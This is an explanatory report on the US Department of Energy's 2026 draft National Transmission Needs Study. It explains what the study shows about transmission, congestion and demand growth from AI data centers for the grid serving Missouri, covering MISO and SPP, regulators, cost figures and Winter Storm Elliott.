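# The 2026 federal grid study and the cost of powering AI data centers in Missouri

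## What did the federal study examine, and how does Missouri get its electricity?

In late August 2026, Missouri news outlets reported that AI data centers, the warehouses of computers where companies train and run AI models, would require large and costly upgrades to the power grid. Their source was the National Transmission Needs Study (the Needs Study), a review of the country's high-voltage power lines that federal law requires the US Department of Energy to conduct every three years. The department had released the current edition on July 9 as a draft for public comment. It divides the whole United States into 20 regions and has no chapter on Missouri.

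### The news story

KBIA, a public radio station in Columbia, first ran the story on Monday, August 24, as *Study: AI growth requires huge electric grid upgrades*, a headline that named no state. The nonprofit network States Newsroom republished the text unchanged on August 27 as Schleis's *Missouri power grid faces costly upgrades* (2026), and KCUR in Kansas City ran it under that headline on August 28.

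The story's headline names Missouri, but the federal figures in the story, on miles of line to replace and growth in electricity use, are all national, and it gives no dollar figure for the state. The Missouri details come from the people Schleis quoted and the companies she named. Katie Jereza, who heads the Department of Energy's Office of Electricity, was in Jefferson City that Monday and told reporters that data centers would pay for the upgrades they cause, citing a voluntary pledge signed by technology companies, utilities and governors. Geoff Marke, chief economist at Missouri's office for utility customers, was worried that households would end up paying. Ameren and Evergy, the state's two largest electric companies, were among nine utilities asking federal regulators to let them build new multi-state lines without competitive bidding.

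The later headline may still describe Missouri fairly, but the evidence for it has to come from other sources, mainly the regional grid operators and the utilities, which draw up plans and cost estimates for particular lines and plants.

Jereza also said that federal money was coming for reconductoring, which means hanging new wires on existing towers so that a line can carry more power. A month later, on September 24, *Advanced transmission projects get $1.9B in DOE funding* (Howland, 2026) reported the department's awards, which the department expects to add 23 gigawatts of grid capacity nationwide. This is almost certainly the money she meant. It did not result from the study, since the department had opened the program in March, four months before the draft came out.

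### Who wrote the study, and why

Since 2005, Section 216 of the Federal Power Act has required the Secretary of Energy to study "electric transmission capacity constraints and congestion" every three years, in consultation with the affected states and Indian tribes. The Department of Energy's Office of Electricity wrote the 2026 draft of this study, the *National Transmission Needs Study* (2026), with contributions from two federal laboratories, Lawrence Berkeley and the National Laboratory of the Rockies. The draft analyzes operating data from the grid and reviews more than 120 recent reports by other organizations.

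The draft takes its central term, "transmission need," from the statute. An area has a transmission need when its lines are too small for the power people want to send over them, or are likely to become so. Congress asked about the lines rather than data centers, which the draft treats as one of several causes of rising demand. The Department of Energy's press release, *DOE's Office of Electricity Publishes 2026 Draft National Transmission Needs Study* (2026), lists data centers first among those causes, followed by new factories and other large industrial loads.

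The draft study covers both AI and the value of more transmission lines between neighboring regions, but news reports emphasized different subjects. Utility Dive's *What can best ease transmission bottlenecks?* (2026), published the day after the draft's release, led with the transmission lines, while the Missouri coverage six weeks later led with AI.

The public had 60 days to comment, until September 7. The Department of Energy also scheduled in-person sessions. Its *Transmission Needs Study Regional Feedback Session* (2026) announced a 90-minute session in Des Moines on August 18 and limited comments to technical matters relevant to the study. The department set the same terms for a session in Denver a week earlier. Organizations that commented in writing included PJM (2026), the grid operator for much of the mid-Atlantic region, which agreed that new lines can make the grid more reliable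 "when appropriately planned and sited". State energy offices responded through their national association, in NASEO's *Comments on the U.S. Department of Energy 2026 National Transmission Needs Study* (2026).

The 2026 study's figures remain provisional because comments can change the text and no final version had appeared by early December. The department incorporated 330 comments into the final version of the previous study, published in 2023, according to RTO Insider's *Will DOE's Transmission Needs Study Spur New Regional, Interregional Lines?*

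### What the study can lead to

The Department of Energy wrote that the study's purpose is to assess needs, leaving industry and the public to propose solutions, and that it is not meant to displace the planning that utilities and regional operators already do. The study does not require anyone to build a transmission line. Planners may use the findings to test their own forecasts, and states may use them when they decide where lines can go.

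The Needs Study has one direct legal effect, which is to serve as part of the evidence when the Secretary of Energy decides whether to designate a "national interest electric transmission corridor" under the same section of the Federal Power Act. A corridor is an area where a shortage of line capacity harms consumers or where the department expects a shortage. In choosing one, the Secretary may consider, among other things, whether a lack of affordable power is holding back the local economy and whether a new line would serve national defense or lower the cost of electricity. Inside a corridor, the department and federal regulators gain extra financing and permitting powers to get lines built. The department has said it will consider the 2026 results in any future designation.

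That route appears inactive for now. In August 2026, about a month after the draft Needs Study came out, Energy Secretary Chris Wright canceled three proposed corridors that had been under review since December 2024: one linking Lake Erie and Canada, one in the Southwest and one for tribal energy access. Wright cited public feedback and accused the previous administration of pursuing a climate agenda that raised costs. The Department of Energy's announcement, *Energy Secretary Announces Cancellation of Three Proposed National Interest Electric Transmission Corridors* (2026), proposed no replacements but listed the draft study among the department's steps toward a stronger grid.

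### How power reaches a customer

Power plants generate electricity, and transmission lines carry it in bulk at high voltage to reduce the energy lost on the way. Substations then lower the voltage, and local distribution lines deliver the power to homes and businesses. In the United States, transmission lines usually operate at between 69 and 765 kilovolts, and those at 230 kilovolts and above carry most of the power that travels long distances. The Needs Study is about transmission, but power plants and local lines also cost money, and a large new customer may need all three.

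A megawatt (MW) measures how fast a customer is using electricity, and a thousand megawatts make a gigawatt (GW). A megawatt-hour (MWh) is the energy used by drawing one megawatt for one hour. The Missouri Public Service Commission's *2025 Annual Report* puts the average new large-load customer at 162.5 MW in 2023, up from 3.2 MW in 2019. A customer drawing 162.5 MW for all 8,760 hours of a year would use about 1.4 million MWh, a third of what Liberty, the smallest of the state's regulated electric companies, sold to all its Missouri customers in 2024.

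The megawatt-hours customers use determine how much fuel power plants burn, but plants and lines must be big enough for peak demand, the highest load in a period, measured in megawatts. Much of that capacity may sit idle the rest of the time. Suppose two factories each use 876,000 MWh a year. The first draws a steady 100 MW, while the second draws up to 200 MW on hot afternoons and well below 100 MW at night. The second factory needs twice as much capacity for the same amount of energy. Engineers express this difference as a load factor, average load divided by peak load, which is 100% for the first factory and 50% for the second.

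The study also depends on the idea of congestion, which arises because each line can carry only so much power. Current heats the wire, and a wire that gets too hot sags toward the trees or loses strength. Operators also have to keep voltage within bounds and make sure the system would stabilize after a sudden failure, so they sometimes have to keep the power on a line well below what its wires could handle. Reconductoring mainly helps with the heat limit.

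When a transmission line reaches its limit, customers generally still get power, but it becomes more expensive. For example, a city might need 600 MW. Distant wind farms could supply all of it at $20 per MWh, but the line to the city can safely carry only 500 MW. The grid operator runs a gas plant near the city to supply the other 100 MW at $50 per MWh. That power costs $30 more per MWh than wind, which adds $3,000 per hour.

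If a data center that draws 150 MW is added in the city, the gas plant has to supply 250 MW, and the extra cost rises to $7,500 an hour. If it is added next to the wind farms instead, and they have power to spare, the line carries no more than before and the cost of congestion does not change. A transmission planner therefore needs to know a data center's location as well as its size.

Operators of the organized power markets calculate a separate price for each point on the grid where power enters or leaves. Apart from small differences due to power losses, these prices are the same everywhere until a line reaches its limit, when they begin to differ from place to place. The Department of Energy uses the price gap, $30 in the example, to find congestion. A bigger line, a new power plant on the city's side, or a cut in the city's demand would close the gap. None of these is necessarily worth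 the money, because a gap that opens for a few hours a year may cost less than the line that would remove it.

### Who supplies Missouri

Four state-regulated, investor-owned companies serve about two-thirds of Missouri households. They own power plants and lines, and households in their territories cannot switch to a competitor. Ameren Missouri serves St. Louis and much of eastern and central Missouri. Evergy's two companies serve the Kansas City area and other parts of the west, and Liberty serves the southwest around Joplin. The customer and sales figures below come from the Missouri Public Service Commission.

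| Company | Regional grid operator | Missouri customers, 2024 | Electricity sold in Missouri, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ameren Missouri | MISO | 1,264,469 | 30.8 million MWh |
| Evergy Missouri West | SPP | 346,783 | 8.5 million MWh |
| Evergy Missouri Metro | SPP | 308,219 | 8.3 million MWh |
| Liberty | SPP | 166,770 | 4.2 million MWh |

In March 2026, Ameren had 40% of Missouri's residential electricity market, the two Evergy companies had 21% between them, and Liberty had 5%, according to Insight Engine, a database of state energy policy. Most of the remaining households buy from customer-owned electric cooperatives or city-owned utilities. The largest city utility on Insight Engine's list, City Utilities of Springfield, had 4% of the market. The Public Service Commission oversees safety at the cooperatives and handles questions about service territory, but it does not set rates for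 the cooperatives or the city utilities. The rates it approves for large customers therefore don't apply to a data center that buys from one of them.

Two regional grid operators serve Missouri, MISO and the Southwest Power Pool (SPP). Each runs a wholesale electricity market across several states, decides from hour to hour which plants should run, and plans the larger transmission lines. MISO covers 15 states and the Canadian province of Manitoba, serves 45 million people and peaked at 121 GW in the summer of 2025, according to its *Missouri Public Service Commission Quarterly Update* (2026). SPP covers the plains to the west. The boundary between them runs through Missouri, so Kansas City and St. Louis are in different markets, under different transmission plans.

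This is also why the Needs Study has no result for Missouri alone. In the supplement to the draft, the Department of Energy put Missouri lines that belong to SPP in a region called SPP South, along with Kansas, Oklahoma and parts of Arkansas, Texas and New Mexico. It put every other line in the state in MISO Central, with Indiana, most of Illinois and parts of Kentucky and Michigan. The figures for both regions therefore mostly reflect other states.

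### Who decides what

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, or FERC, regulates interstate transmission and the wholesale power markets, and therefore MISO and SPP. Its Order 1920, issued in 2024, requires transmission providers to plan at least 20 years ahead, repeat this planning every five years, and adopt default rules for dividing the cost of long-term regional lines roughly according to who benefits. FERC is also considering the request by Ameren, Evergy and seven other utilities to avoid competitive bidding, and how very large customers should connect to the grid. On large customers, it issued a "show-cause" order in 2026, which requires the recipient to defend its current rules or change them, partly to stop large loads from shifting costs onto existing customers. SPP asked for more time, and its *Missouri Public Service Commission Third Quarter RTO Update* (2026) reports that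 FERC paused the case on August 14 to let SPP finish new rules by November 20.

The Missouri Public Service Commission regulates the four investor-owned companies. The governor appoints its five members to six-year terms with the consent of the state senate. They hold hearings much like trials and decide what the companies may charge, and Missouri's courts can review their decisions. They also approve particular projects, which in the 2025 fiscal year included the 800 MW Castle Bluff power plant in St. Louis County and one transmission facility, a $28 million substation in Cooper County. A 2025 state law, Senate Bill 4, also requires the commission to set rates under which large customers pay their own share of costs, as described in the commission's *Utility Tariffs for Large Load Customers in Missouri*.

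The commission can influence decisions about regional lines but doesn't make the final ones. It represents Missouri in cases before FERC, and its chair, Kayla Hahn, sits on a committee of state regulators at SPP. News coverage can confuse the views of the commission's professional staff with those of the commission itself. The staff takes part in each case as a separate party, and a Missouri Public Service Commission fact sheet for reporters warns that staff recommendations are not the commission's official position and carry no more weight than other testimony.

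The Missouri Office of Public Counsel, where Marke works, has a legal duty to represent the public before the commission but makes no decisions itself. It can appeal rulings it thinks are unreasonable or unlawful to the state's Court of Appeals. Marke's warning about household bills in the August story is therefore an advocate's view of a question that FERC and the commission will settle. Jereza's assurance that data centers will pay calls for similar care because the Department of Energy does not set Missouri's electric rates.

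## How did the study measure the need for new power lines, and what did it find?

The Department of Energy's draft study concluded that the country needs more transmission lines, mainly to meet growing demand for electricity. It drew on construction records from 2016 to 2024, differences in wholesale power prices between locations, more than 120 reports by other organizations, and two computer models of the national grid that run to 2050. The records and prices cover only past conditions. To assess future needs, the department relied on existing plans, forecasts and models, most more than a year old when the draft came out. The draft does not estimate how many miles of new line the country needs or what they would cost.

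### The construction record

The construction records come from a commercial database run by the data company Yes Energy. According to the supplement to the draft, Department of Energy staff exported the data in January 2025, assigned each line to a region based on where its two ends were, and converted all costs to 2024 dollars. They counted a line in the year it began to carry power and included upgrades and rebuilds as well as new lines.

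By this count, developers finished 85,000 circuit-miles in nine years, about 16% of the existing transmission system in the lower 48 states. A circuit-mile is one mile of one circuit, so a mile of towers carrying two circuits counts as two. About two-thirds of the mileage was at 69 or 138 kilovolts, the low end of the transmission range, and only 4% was at 500 kilovolts or more. Lines between the study's regions or into another country made up about 150 of the 9,400 circuit-miles finished in an average year.

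These lines cost an average of $13 billion a year. That figure is probably a minimum, because some projects in the database have no recorded cost. It also leaves out spending on lines that were still under construction and the cost of running and maintaining old ones.

The study's database records between 8,700 and 12,500 circuit-miles completed in every year from 2016 to 2023, but only about 3,600 in 2024. This drop is weak evidence that construction has slumped. The department still describes the pace as steady and notes that projects take years and often finish in bunches. Some 2024 projects may also have been recorded too late to be counted, since staff exported the data within weeks of the year's end. The draft also cites federal regulators' report that California's grid operator alone completed 2,000 circuit-miles of reliability projects that year. That would be more than half the national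 total in the database, which suggests an undercount.

### Why developers built these lines

The database gives each project one main cause.

| Main cause | Share of circuit-miles, 2016–2024 | What the label covers |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | 38% | Keeping the grid within reliability standards |
| Aging equipment | 20% | Replacing or modernizing lines near the end of their lives |
| Load growth | 17% | Serving higher demand |
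| Generation | 13% | Connecting new or modified power plants |
| Hardening and security | 5% | Protecting the grid from storms, fire and attack |
| Unknown or other | 5% | No known cause, or one outside these categories |
| Public policy | Under 1% | Meeting government targets |
| Congestion | 0.5% | Giving customers access to cheaper power |

Texas accounts for about 6,500 circuit-miles of the load-growth total, or close to half. Elsewhere, growing demand was a fairly small recorded cause of new lines. That makes sense because planners approved many of these lines when demand was growing slowly. PJM, the mid-Atlantic grid operator, told the department that its own demand grew only modestly until the early 2020s.

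But the labels probably understate the role of demand. If a town grows until its line is at risk of overloading, the line no longer meets reliability standards, and a planner may well record the fix under "reliability." The Department of Energy describes cases like this. In 2023, PJM asked developers for projects to fix reliability violations, and data center demand had caused some of those violations. California's grid operator listed 19 projects as reliability projects in a plan that responded to load growth and electrification. Data centers have no category of their own, so no one can tell from the records how many miles of line they have caused.

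The department's statement that load growth is now the main cause of future need is based instead on its staff's review of plans from grid operators and utilities across the country. These planners gave load growth as their main reason for new lines, but also cited old equipment, retiring power plants and new plants waiting to connect. The draft doesn't divide future mileage by cause, so readers can't use it to work out how far the 17% share will rise.

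### What a price gap measures

Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory used the price gaps that arise when power lines are full to estimate where more capacity would be valuable. They compared hourly wholesale prices within 65 pairs of places from 2012 through 2023. The price gap in a given hour is roughly what one more megawatt of line capacity would have saved, by letting a megawatt-hour of cheaper power replace a more expensive one.

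Suppose a power line joins West City and East City. For three-quarters of the year, the line has spare capacity and the two cities pay the same price. On windy days, West City has plenty of cheap power, the line reaches its limit carrying it east, and East City pays $20 more per megawatt-hour than West City. In a few cold spells, West City's plants fail, the line reaches its limit in the other direction, and West City pays $80 more than East City.

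| Condition of the line | Hours a year | Price gap per MWh | Yearly value of one more megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Room to spare | 6,570 | $0 | $0 |
| Full, carrying power east | 1,752 | $20 | $35,040 |
| Full, carrying power west | 438 | $80 | $35,040 |
| Whole year | 8,760 | $8 (average) | $70,080 |

The savings on power alone justify adding a megawatt of capacity if it costs $50,000 a year, but not if it costs $100,000. At the higher cost, justifying the line requires other benefits, such as fewer blackouts.

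The value in the last row applies only to the next megawatt of capacity. As the line gets bigger, more of the cheaper power reaches the city where power is expensive, the gap between the two prices narrows, and each additional megawatt saves less. Multiplying $70,080 by 1,000 would therefore overstate the value of a 1,000 MW line. The method also relies on past prices, and a new power plant or data center at either end of the line could change future prices.

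The laboratory found that the average price gap for a typical link between two market regions was about $15 per megawatt-hour, or roughly $131,000 a year for each additional megawatt. The gap was about $35 for a typical link between two of the country's three main grids, which cover the East, the West and most of Texas and have few connections to one another. Links within a single region generally had smaller gaps. The Southeast has no organized market and publishes no comparable prices, so the researchers estimated the gaps in two other ways and got about $10 for links with neighboring regions. One of those analyses was still unpublished when the department released the draft.

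Developers have built very little where the price gaps are widest, even though a wide gap shows that more capacity would be useful. The department names several obstacles, including the need for permits from many jurisdictions, local opposition, and disputes over who benefits from a line and who should pay for it.

### A few hundred hours a year

About half of the value of hypothetical new links in the laboratory's analysis came from 5% of hours, equivalent to about 18 days a year. The most common reason for the high value in those hours was that demand or supply differed from what operators had expected 12 to 36 hours earlier. Cold weather and very high demand came next, followed by high output from wind and solar plants. The draft's summary applies the 5% figure to "congestion costs," which are different from the link value that the laboratory measured.

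Because so much of a new line's value comes in so few hours, other measures can compete with it. A large customer that cuts its use of grid power during those hours also narrows the gap, and data centers with their own generators can do this, at least for a while. NOTUS's *Trump’s Draft Report on the State of the Nation’s Power Grid* reported that Energy Secretary Chris Wright told grid operators to push data centers onto their generators during an East Coast heat wave shortly before the draft's release.

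The same few hours matter for preventing blackouts. Another Berkeley analysis took the 100 hours each year when each region's grid was under the most strain, measured by demand minus wind and solar output. Most neighboring regions shared 16% to 50% of those hours, so a strained region would often have had a neighbor with power to spare. For New York and the regions next to it, the overlap was over 70%, so they would have had less power to share. The Department of Energy acknowledges that this analysis cannot show how much additional capacity would be best, partly because it ignores what existing lines can carry.

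### The national cost of congestion

The draft puts the cost of congestion at $21 billion in 2022, $11 billion in 2023 and $12 billion in 2024. These totals come from the consulting firm Grid Strategies, which added up the congestion charges that grid operators reported. For areas without an organized market, the firm assumed that congestion costs were similar, relative to demand, to those in areas with one.

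A congestion charge is the price gap multiplied by all the power flowing over the full line, so it can be much larger than the extra cost of generating the power. In the earlier example of a city at the end of a full 500 MW line, running the local gas plant added $3,000 an hour to the cost of generation. But everyone in the city pays the gas plant's price of $50 per megawatt-hour, while the distant wind farms receive only $20. The grid operator collects the $30 difference on each of the 500 megawatt-hours that cross the line every hour, for a total of $15,000. Operators pass this money on to holders of financial rights, many of them utilities, and customers may get some of it back. New lines would therefore save the country less than the full $12 billion a year, even if they removed all congestion.

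The totals also depend heavily on the price of natural gas. Congestion costs fell by almost half between 2022 and 2023, although developers built lines at about the usual rate. Gas had been expensive in 2022, and a severe winter storm hit much of the country that December. When a line is full, the plants that replace the power it can't carry often burn gas, so congestion costs customers more when gas is expensive. A single year's total is therefore a poor guide to whether the grid is getting better or worse.

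The draft cites a forecast by Grid Strategies that congestion costs will keep rising because of slow line construction and the replacement of retiring plants. Utility Dive reported this as the department's own forecast. The draft's figures stop at 2024, but more recent data may support the forecast. NOTUS put congestion costs in PJM's territory alone at $7.3 billion in 2025, up from just over $1 billion in 2023.

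### How much demand will grow

The draft's national demand forecasts come mainly from six organizations:

- the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the grid's reliability standards
- the Energy Information Administration (EIA), the government's energy statistics agency
- the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a nonprofit that works closely with utilities
- Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory
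- FERC, the federal energy regulator
- McKinsey, a consulting firm

| Original source | Published | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| NERC | December 2024 | US electricity use rises 25% from 2024 to 2034 |
| EIA | April 2025 | Demand rises 16% by 2034 and 31% by 2040 |
| EPRI | October 2024 | Demand rises 30% to 46% from 2020 to 2035 |
| Lawrence Berkeley | December 2024 | Data centers use 6.7% to 12% of US electricity by 2028 |
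| FERC | March 2025 | Data center demand grows by 13 to 55 GW by 2030 |

NERC's and the EIA's forecasts of total electricity demand in 2034 differ by nine percentage points. Applied to 2024 consumption, that difference is about 385 terawatt-hours a year (a terawatt-hour is a million megawatt-hours). This is almost as much as the growth in data center demand by 2030 in the highest projections the draft includes from Lawrence Berkeley, EPRI and McKinsey, which is just over 400 terawatt-hours. NERC based its forecast on those of grid operators and utilities.

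The data center forecasts have wide ranges too. Lawrence Berkeley expected data centers' electricity use to grow by 13% to 27% a year from 2023 to 2028, enough to not quite double it at the low end and more than triple it at the high end. FERC's high figure is four times its low one. The commission cited uncertainty about equipment supplies, the availability of power plants, efficiency gains, and how flexible data centers will be about when they use power. EPRI also made estimates for each state. The draft lists Virginia, Texas, Arizona and Oregon among the states with some of the largest expected increases, and does not mention Missouri in that passage.

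In its most direct statement about AI, the draft says, citing the Lawrence Berkeley report, that many utilities and industry analysts see AI data centers as the main driver of rising demand. The department did not itself estimate how much of the growth comes from AI. The draft also lists cryptocurrency mining, new factories, and the switch to electric vehicles and heating as sources of growth.

These forecasts were already old by July 2026. PJM's 2026 forecast of future peak demand was about 40 GW, or nearly 20%, higher than its 2022 forecast, and PJM cited data centers as a major reason. The department warns that expectations about large loads are "rapidly evolving in 2026."

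Changes of this size matter because the cost of lines can rise much faster than demand. New England's grid operator has estimated that its region would need nearly $25 billion of new transmission to serve a peak of 57 GW in 2050, but only $15 billion if the peak were held to 51 GW. Lowering the peak by about a tenth would cut the cost by about 40%. These figures are specific to New England, but they show how an error in a demand forecast can lead to a much larger percentage error in a construction budget.

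### Lines that need replacing anyway

Much of the grid dates from the 1960s and 1970s and is reaching the end of its useful life. The draft uses an estimate that about 4,000 circuit-miles will need replacement every year for the next few decades, at roughly $10 billion a year. Pfeifenberger and Tsoukalis of the Brattle Group, a consulting firm, published that estimate in June 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out. These lines need replacing with or without AI, although a utility that expects new data centers may install a bigger line when it replaces an old one.

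The construction records suggest that replacement is running behind. They list aging equipment as the reason for 17,600 circuit-miles over nine years, or just under 2,000 a year, which is half of Brattle's figure. The actual shortfall may be smaller than this, because some projects listed under reliability or load growth also replaced old wires.

Brattle's numbers are also a check on the $13 billion average for yearly construction. The draft describes $10 billion as about a third of recent annual transmission investment, which implies a total of around $30 billion a year. Brattle's estimate also has a higher cost per mile, about $2.5 million compared with $1.4 million in the construction records. The two sources cover different kinds of spending, so they don't have to match exactly, but missing costs in the database probably explain part of the difference.

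### The two national models

For the period to 2050, the department used two existing studies from late 2024: its own *National Transmission Planning Study* and the *Standard Scenarios* report of the National Renewable Energy Laboratory, since renamed the National Laboratory of the Rockies. Both use a capacity expansion model. Researchers enter assumptions about future demand, fuel prices, construction costs and government policy, and the model calculates the cheapest set of power plants and transmission lines that would meet the demand.

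The Department of Energy reports that the need for transmission in these models rises closely with demand, but the chapter doesn't give the numbers. A post on a climate advocacy group's forum, *New DOE National Transmission Needs Study*, gives some figures, but they appear to come from the department's 2024 planning study, which the writer seems to have mistaken for the Needs Study. By those figures, the national transmission system would grow to between 2.1 and 2.6 times its 2020 size by 2050.

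The researchers assumed that demand would grow, so results like these can't confirm that it will, but they can show that building lines is often a cheap way to serve higher demand if it arrives. The results also depend on which power plants get built. Across the national studies reviewed by Mai (2026) in *What can we learn from US national transmission studies?*, transmission grew with total generation and with the amount of wind and solar power. Wind and solar farms are often far from cities, so a future with fewer of them might need fewer long lines even if demand were the same. The department acknowledges that both models may be out of date, and it lists plant costs, retirements, taxes and regulation among the factors that could change the results.

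### How others responded

NOTUS found that the shift to clean energy, a central concern of the previous edition in 2023, got only passing mentions in 2026, while data centers had become a main focus. Tamborrino (2026), in *Energy Department unveils draft electric transmission needs study*, contrasted the new focus on bottlenecks with the Biden administration's interest in long-distance lines for renewable power. The 2023 edition was also more specific about future needs. Its main finding was that the country should increase the lines between regions fivefold by 2035, according to RTO Insider's *DOE to Sign up as Off-taker for 3 Transmission Projects*.

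Two administrations with very different energy policies have now concluded that the country needs more transmission, which makes that conclusion more credible than if only one had reached it. The choice of which cause to put first looks more political, and the construction records don't support putting data centers first for the years they cover.

The American Public Power Association, which represents city-owned and other public utilities, worried about how people would use the study. In joint comments, it and the Large Public Power Council asked the department to state plainly that the study identifies needs rather than solutions, and to explain what its economic and reliability findings do not establish. They also wanted the final version to say that utilities should meet these needs at the lowest reasonable cost to consumers. The request about limits seems fair because a reader could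 easily take a $12 billion congestion cost or a $35 price gap as proof that a particular line is worth building, when neither figure includes the cost of the line.

PJM had the opposite concern, writing that the draft "materially understates" the need for transmission in its territory because the discussion largely stops in 2023. PJM's board has approved about $25 billion of projects since then, and the draft includes only the earliest major round. The two later rounds contain about 1,200 circuit-miles of new line at 500 kilovolts or more. By comparison, the draft lists roughly 3,400 circuit-miles at those voltages for the whole country over nine years, including rebuilds. PJM expects the new lines to enter service between 2027 and 2032, so a count of finished lines would not include any of them.

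PJM's complaint applies less to Missouri because, as PJM pointed out, the draft gives more recent information about MISO and SPP, the two grid operators that serve the state. That information includes the cost and purpose of major projects in their 2024 plans.

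## What does the study show about the grid that serves Missouri?

For Missouri, the Department of Energy's draft mainly shows that power has had trouble moving from west to east, on the SPP side and during severe winter weather. The department attributes this to wind power, weak west-east connections, equipment outages and storms, and doesn't link any of it to data centers in Missouri.

### Which regions cover the state

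The Department of Energy's supplement assigns SPP's Missouri lines to SPP South and all other Missouri lines to MISO Central. MISO Central therefore includes lines that belong to neither SPP nor MISO, such as those of Associated Electric Cooperative, which supplies rural cooperatives in the state. No Missouri line counts toward SPP North or the Southeast region, even though those regions begin at the state's borders with Nebraska and Tennessee.

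Department staff also counted lines between regions separately, as "interregional." A new line from Kansas City to St. Louis could lie entirely within Missouri and still appear in neither region's total, because it would run from SPP's territory to MISO's. The regional totals would also exclude lines from Missouri into Iowa, Nebraska or Tennessee. These could be some of the most useful lines to know about for a state on the border between two power markets.

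Missouri is a small part of both regions. The department's figures imply that customers use about 285 million MWh a year in MISO Central and about 187 million in SPP South. Ameren's Missouri sales are about 11% of the MISO Central total, and Evergy and Liberty's combined Missouri sales are about 11% of the SPP South total. Counting cooperatives and city utilities would raise the state's share somewhat.

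### How much developers built

The Department of Energy gives yearly averages for new, upgraded and rebuilt lines that entered service from 2016 to 2024. The table includes SPP North for comparison because many of SPP's own statistics cover both halves of its territory.

| Region | Cost per year (2024 dollars) | Cost per MWh of demand | Circuit-miles per year | Circuit-miles per million MWh of demand |
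|---|---|---|---|---|
| MISO Central (includes eastern Missouri) | $1.3 billion | $4.60 | 980 | 3.4 |
| SPP South (includes western Missouri) | $520 million | $2.80 | 470 | 2.5 |
| SPP North (no Missouri lines) | $220 million | $4.20 | 230 | 4.3 |
| United States | $13 billion | $3.50 | 9,400 | 2.5 |

Developers in MISO Central built about a third more transmission relative to demand than the national average. Those in SPP South built an average number of miles at below-average cost. Reliability was the most common reason for building in most regions. The department names several exceptions, including Texas, where load growth came first, and SPP North, where new power plants did, but neither of Missouri's two regions is among them.

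This table can't give a reliable figure for Missouri. Multiplying each region's cost per MWh by the Missouri sales of the four investor-owned companies gives about $200 million a year, but this assumes that developers spent at the same rate in Missouri as in Indiana or Oklahoma. Among regions in the lower 48 states, spending ranged from $0.89 per MWh in Nevada, Utah and a small part of California to $9 in New England, and it could vary just as much within a region. The calculation also leaves out lines that cross a regional border and projects with no recorded cost. Even a correct figure would cover only lines already built, while the August news story was about future upgrades.

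### Congestion in MISO and SPP

Two electricity markets, MISO and SPP, meet in Missouri. According to the draft's 2023 figures, congestion cost less than $1 per MWh of demand in MISO and more than $4 in SPP. SPP, Texas and California were the three most congested markets in the country. The MISO and SPP figures are averages for whole markets, so they don't show how congested the lines around St. Louis or Kansas City were.

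The MISO figure also looks too low. Elsewhere in the same chapter, the department puts MISO's 2023 congestion costs at $1.1 billion at day-ahead prices and $1.8 billion at real-time prices. MISO's three regions use roughly 650 million MWh a year, so those totals work out to about $1.70 or $2.80 per MWh. The department cautions that its per-MWh figures are best estimates because operators differ in what they count, which may explain the mismatch. SPP still appears to have worse congestion than MISO, but the gap may be much smaller than the chart shows.

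Geography explains much of SPP's congestion. Coal is cheapest near Wyoming's mines, close to SPP's northwestern corner, and costs more the farther trains haul it. Wind farms are mostly in the west and gas plants mostly in the south. Power therefore tends to be cheaper in the northwest than in the southeast, and historically few lines have connected west and east. In 2023, congestion persisted along SPP's southeastern edge, from northern Missouri to southern Oklahoma, where generation shifts from wind to conventional plants.

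This is the draft's most specific finding about everyday congestion in Missouri. A data center built on the side of those full lines where power is more expensive would add to the congestion, while one on the cheaper side might not. The draft doesn't give prices for particular places in Missouri, so it can't be used to determine how a given site would affect the grid. The Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory maps it refers to would be a better place to start, since they show congestion on individual lines and substations from 2022 to 2024.

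The most congested line in SPP's territory in 2023 ran between Charlie Creek and Watford City in North Dakota, and SPP's market monitor blamed the congestion on 220 MW of new commercial demand. That is only somewhat more than the 162.5 MW that the Missouri Public Service Commission gives as the average size of a new large-load customer in 2023. A single large customer can overload a weak part of the grid, but a line in rural North Dakota is poor evidence about the stronger network around a city.

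In MISO, insufficient line capacity for new wind farms caused 45% of the congestion in 2023, as measured at real-time prices. Total congestion fell by about half from 2022 to 2023, as natural gas became cheaper and wind output declined.

Some of MISO's congestion can be fixed without construction. Cold air cools a wire, so a line can safely carry more power on a cold day than on a hot one, but operators often use a fixed limit. MISO's independent market monitor, Potomac Economics, estimated that adjusting limits for air temperature and allowing higher limits during short emergencies would have saved $270 million in 2023, or 15% of the $1.8 billion in real-time congestion costs.

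A grid can have low congestion and still be expensive. New England has spent heavily on lines, and its congestion costs averaged just $0.37 per MWh from 2021 to 2023. But its customers paid about $22 per MWh for transmission in 2023, more than twice the average in other organized markets. Relative to demand, Texas spent more on lines than MISO but was still among the most congested markets.

### Winter Storm Elliott

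In December 2022, Winter Storm Elliott caused problems on both sides of Missouri's grid. Strong winds made the cold feel worse and increased demand for heating. They were also expected to increase output from wind farms on the plains, which added to congestion on lines carrying power east into Missouri. With some equipment also out of service, voltage fell too low on one SPP member company's system, and the company cut off some customers to raise it. The draft does not name the company or give the number of customers who lost power, and it is unclear whether they were all in Missouri.

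MISO had enough power plants running to meet its own demand and send about 1 GW to Associated Electric Cooperative, 0.5 GW to SPP and 1.1 GW to the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), the federal power company across Missouri's southeastern border. But it still had to declare an emergency to call on extra resources, because of high demand, plant failures in its southern states and full transmission lines. It also declared two local transmission emergencies, one in Wisconsin and one in Missouri, because of severe congestion.

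During the same storm, SPP cut wind output by about 3 GW because its lines couldn't deliver the power, while TVA had rolling blackouts. Missouri lies between the two. The American Council on Renewable Energy, a trade group that favors building more lines, estimated that a modest increase in transmission capacity between regions would have saved the Southeast nearly $100 million over five days.

Winter Storm Uri had also shown the limits of the power lines in February 2021. SPP ordered its members to cut off customers for the first time. MISO had enough power overall but couldn't get it to everyone who needed it, and cut demand for two hours.

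These storms are the draft's best evidence that Missouri's lines can be inadequate when customers need them most. Elliott struck less than a month after the release of ChatGPT, before the boom in AI data centers, so the storms don't show how AI affects the grid. New data centers that add demand in the same places could make the next such storm harder to manage, unless they can cut their power use or run their own generators.

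### What the two regions need

A chart in the executive summary sorts the current needs of all 20 regions into four kinds:

- better reliability and resilience
- less congestion within the region
- more capacity to exchange power with neighboring regions
- access to neighbors' power plants when supplies are short

These categories describe problems rather than causes, so a need in any of them could come from data centers, storms, wind farms or old equipment. The department refers readers to the supplement for the chart's methods, but the supplement doesn't explain how staff decided which needs each region has.

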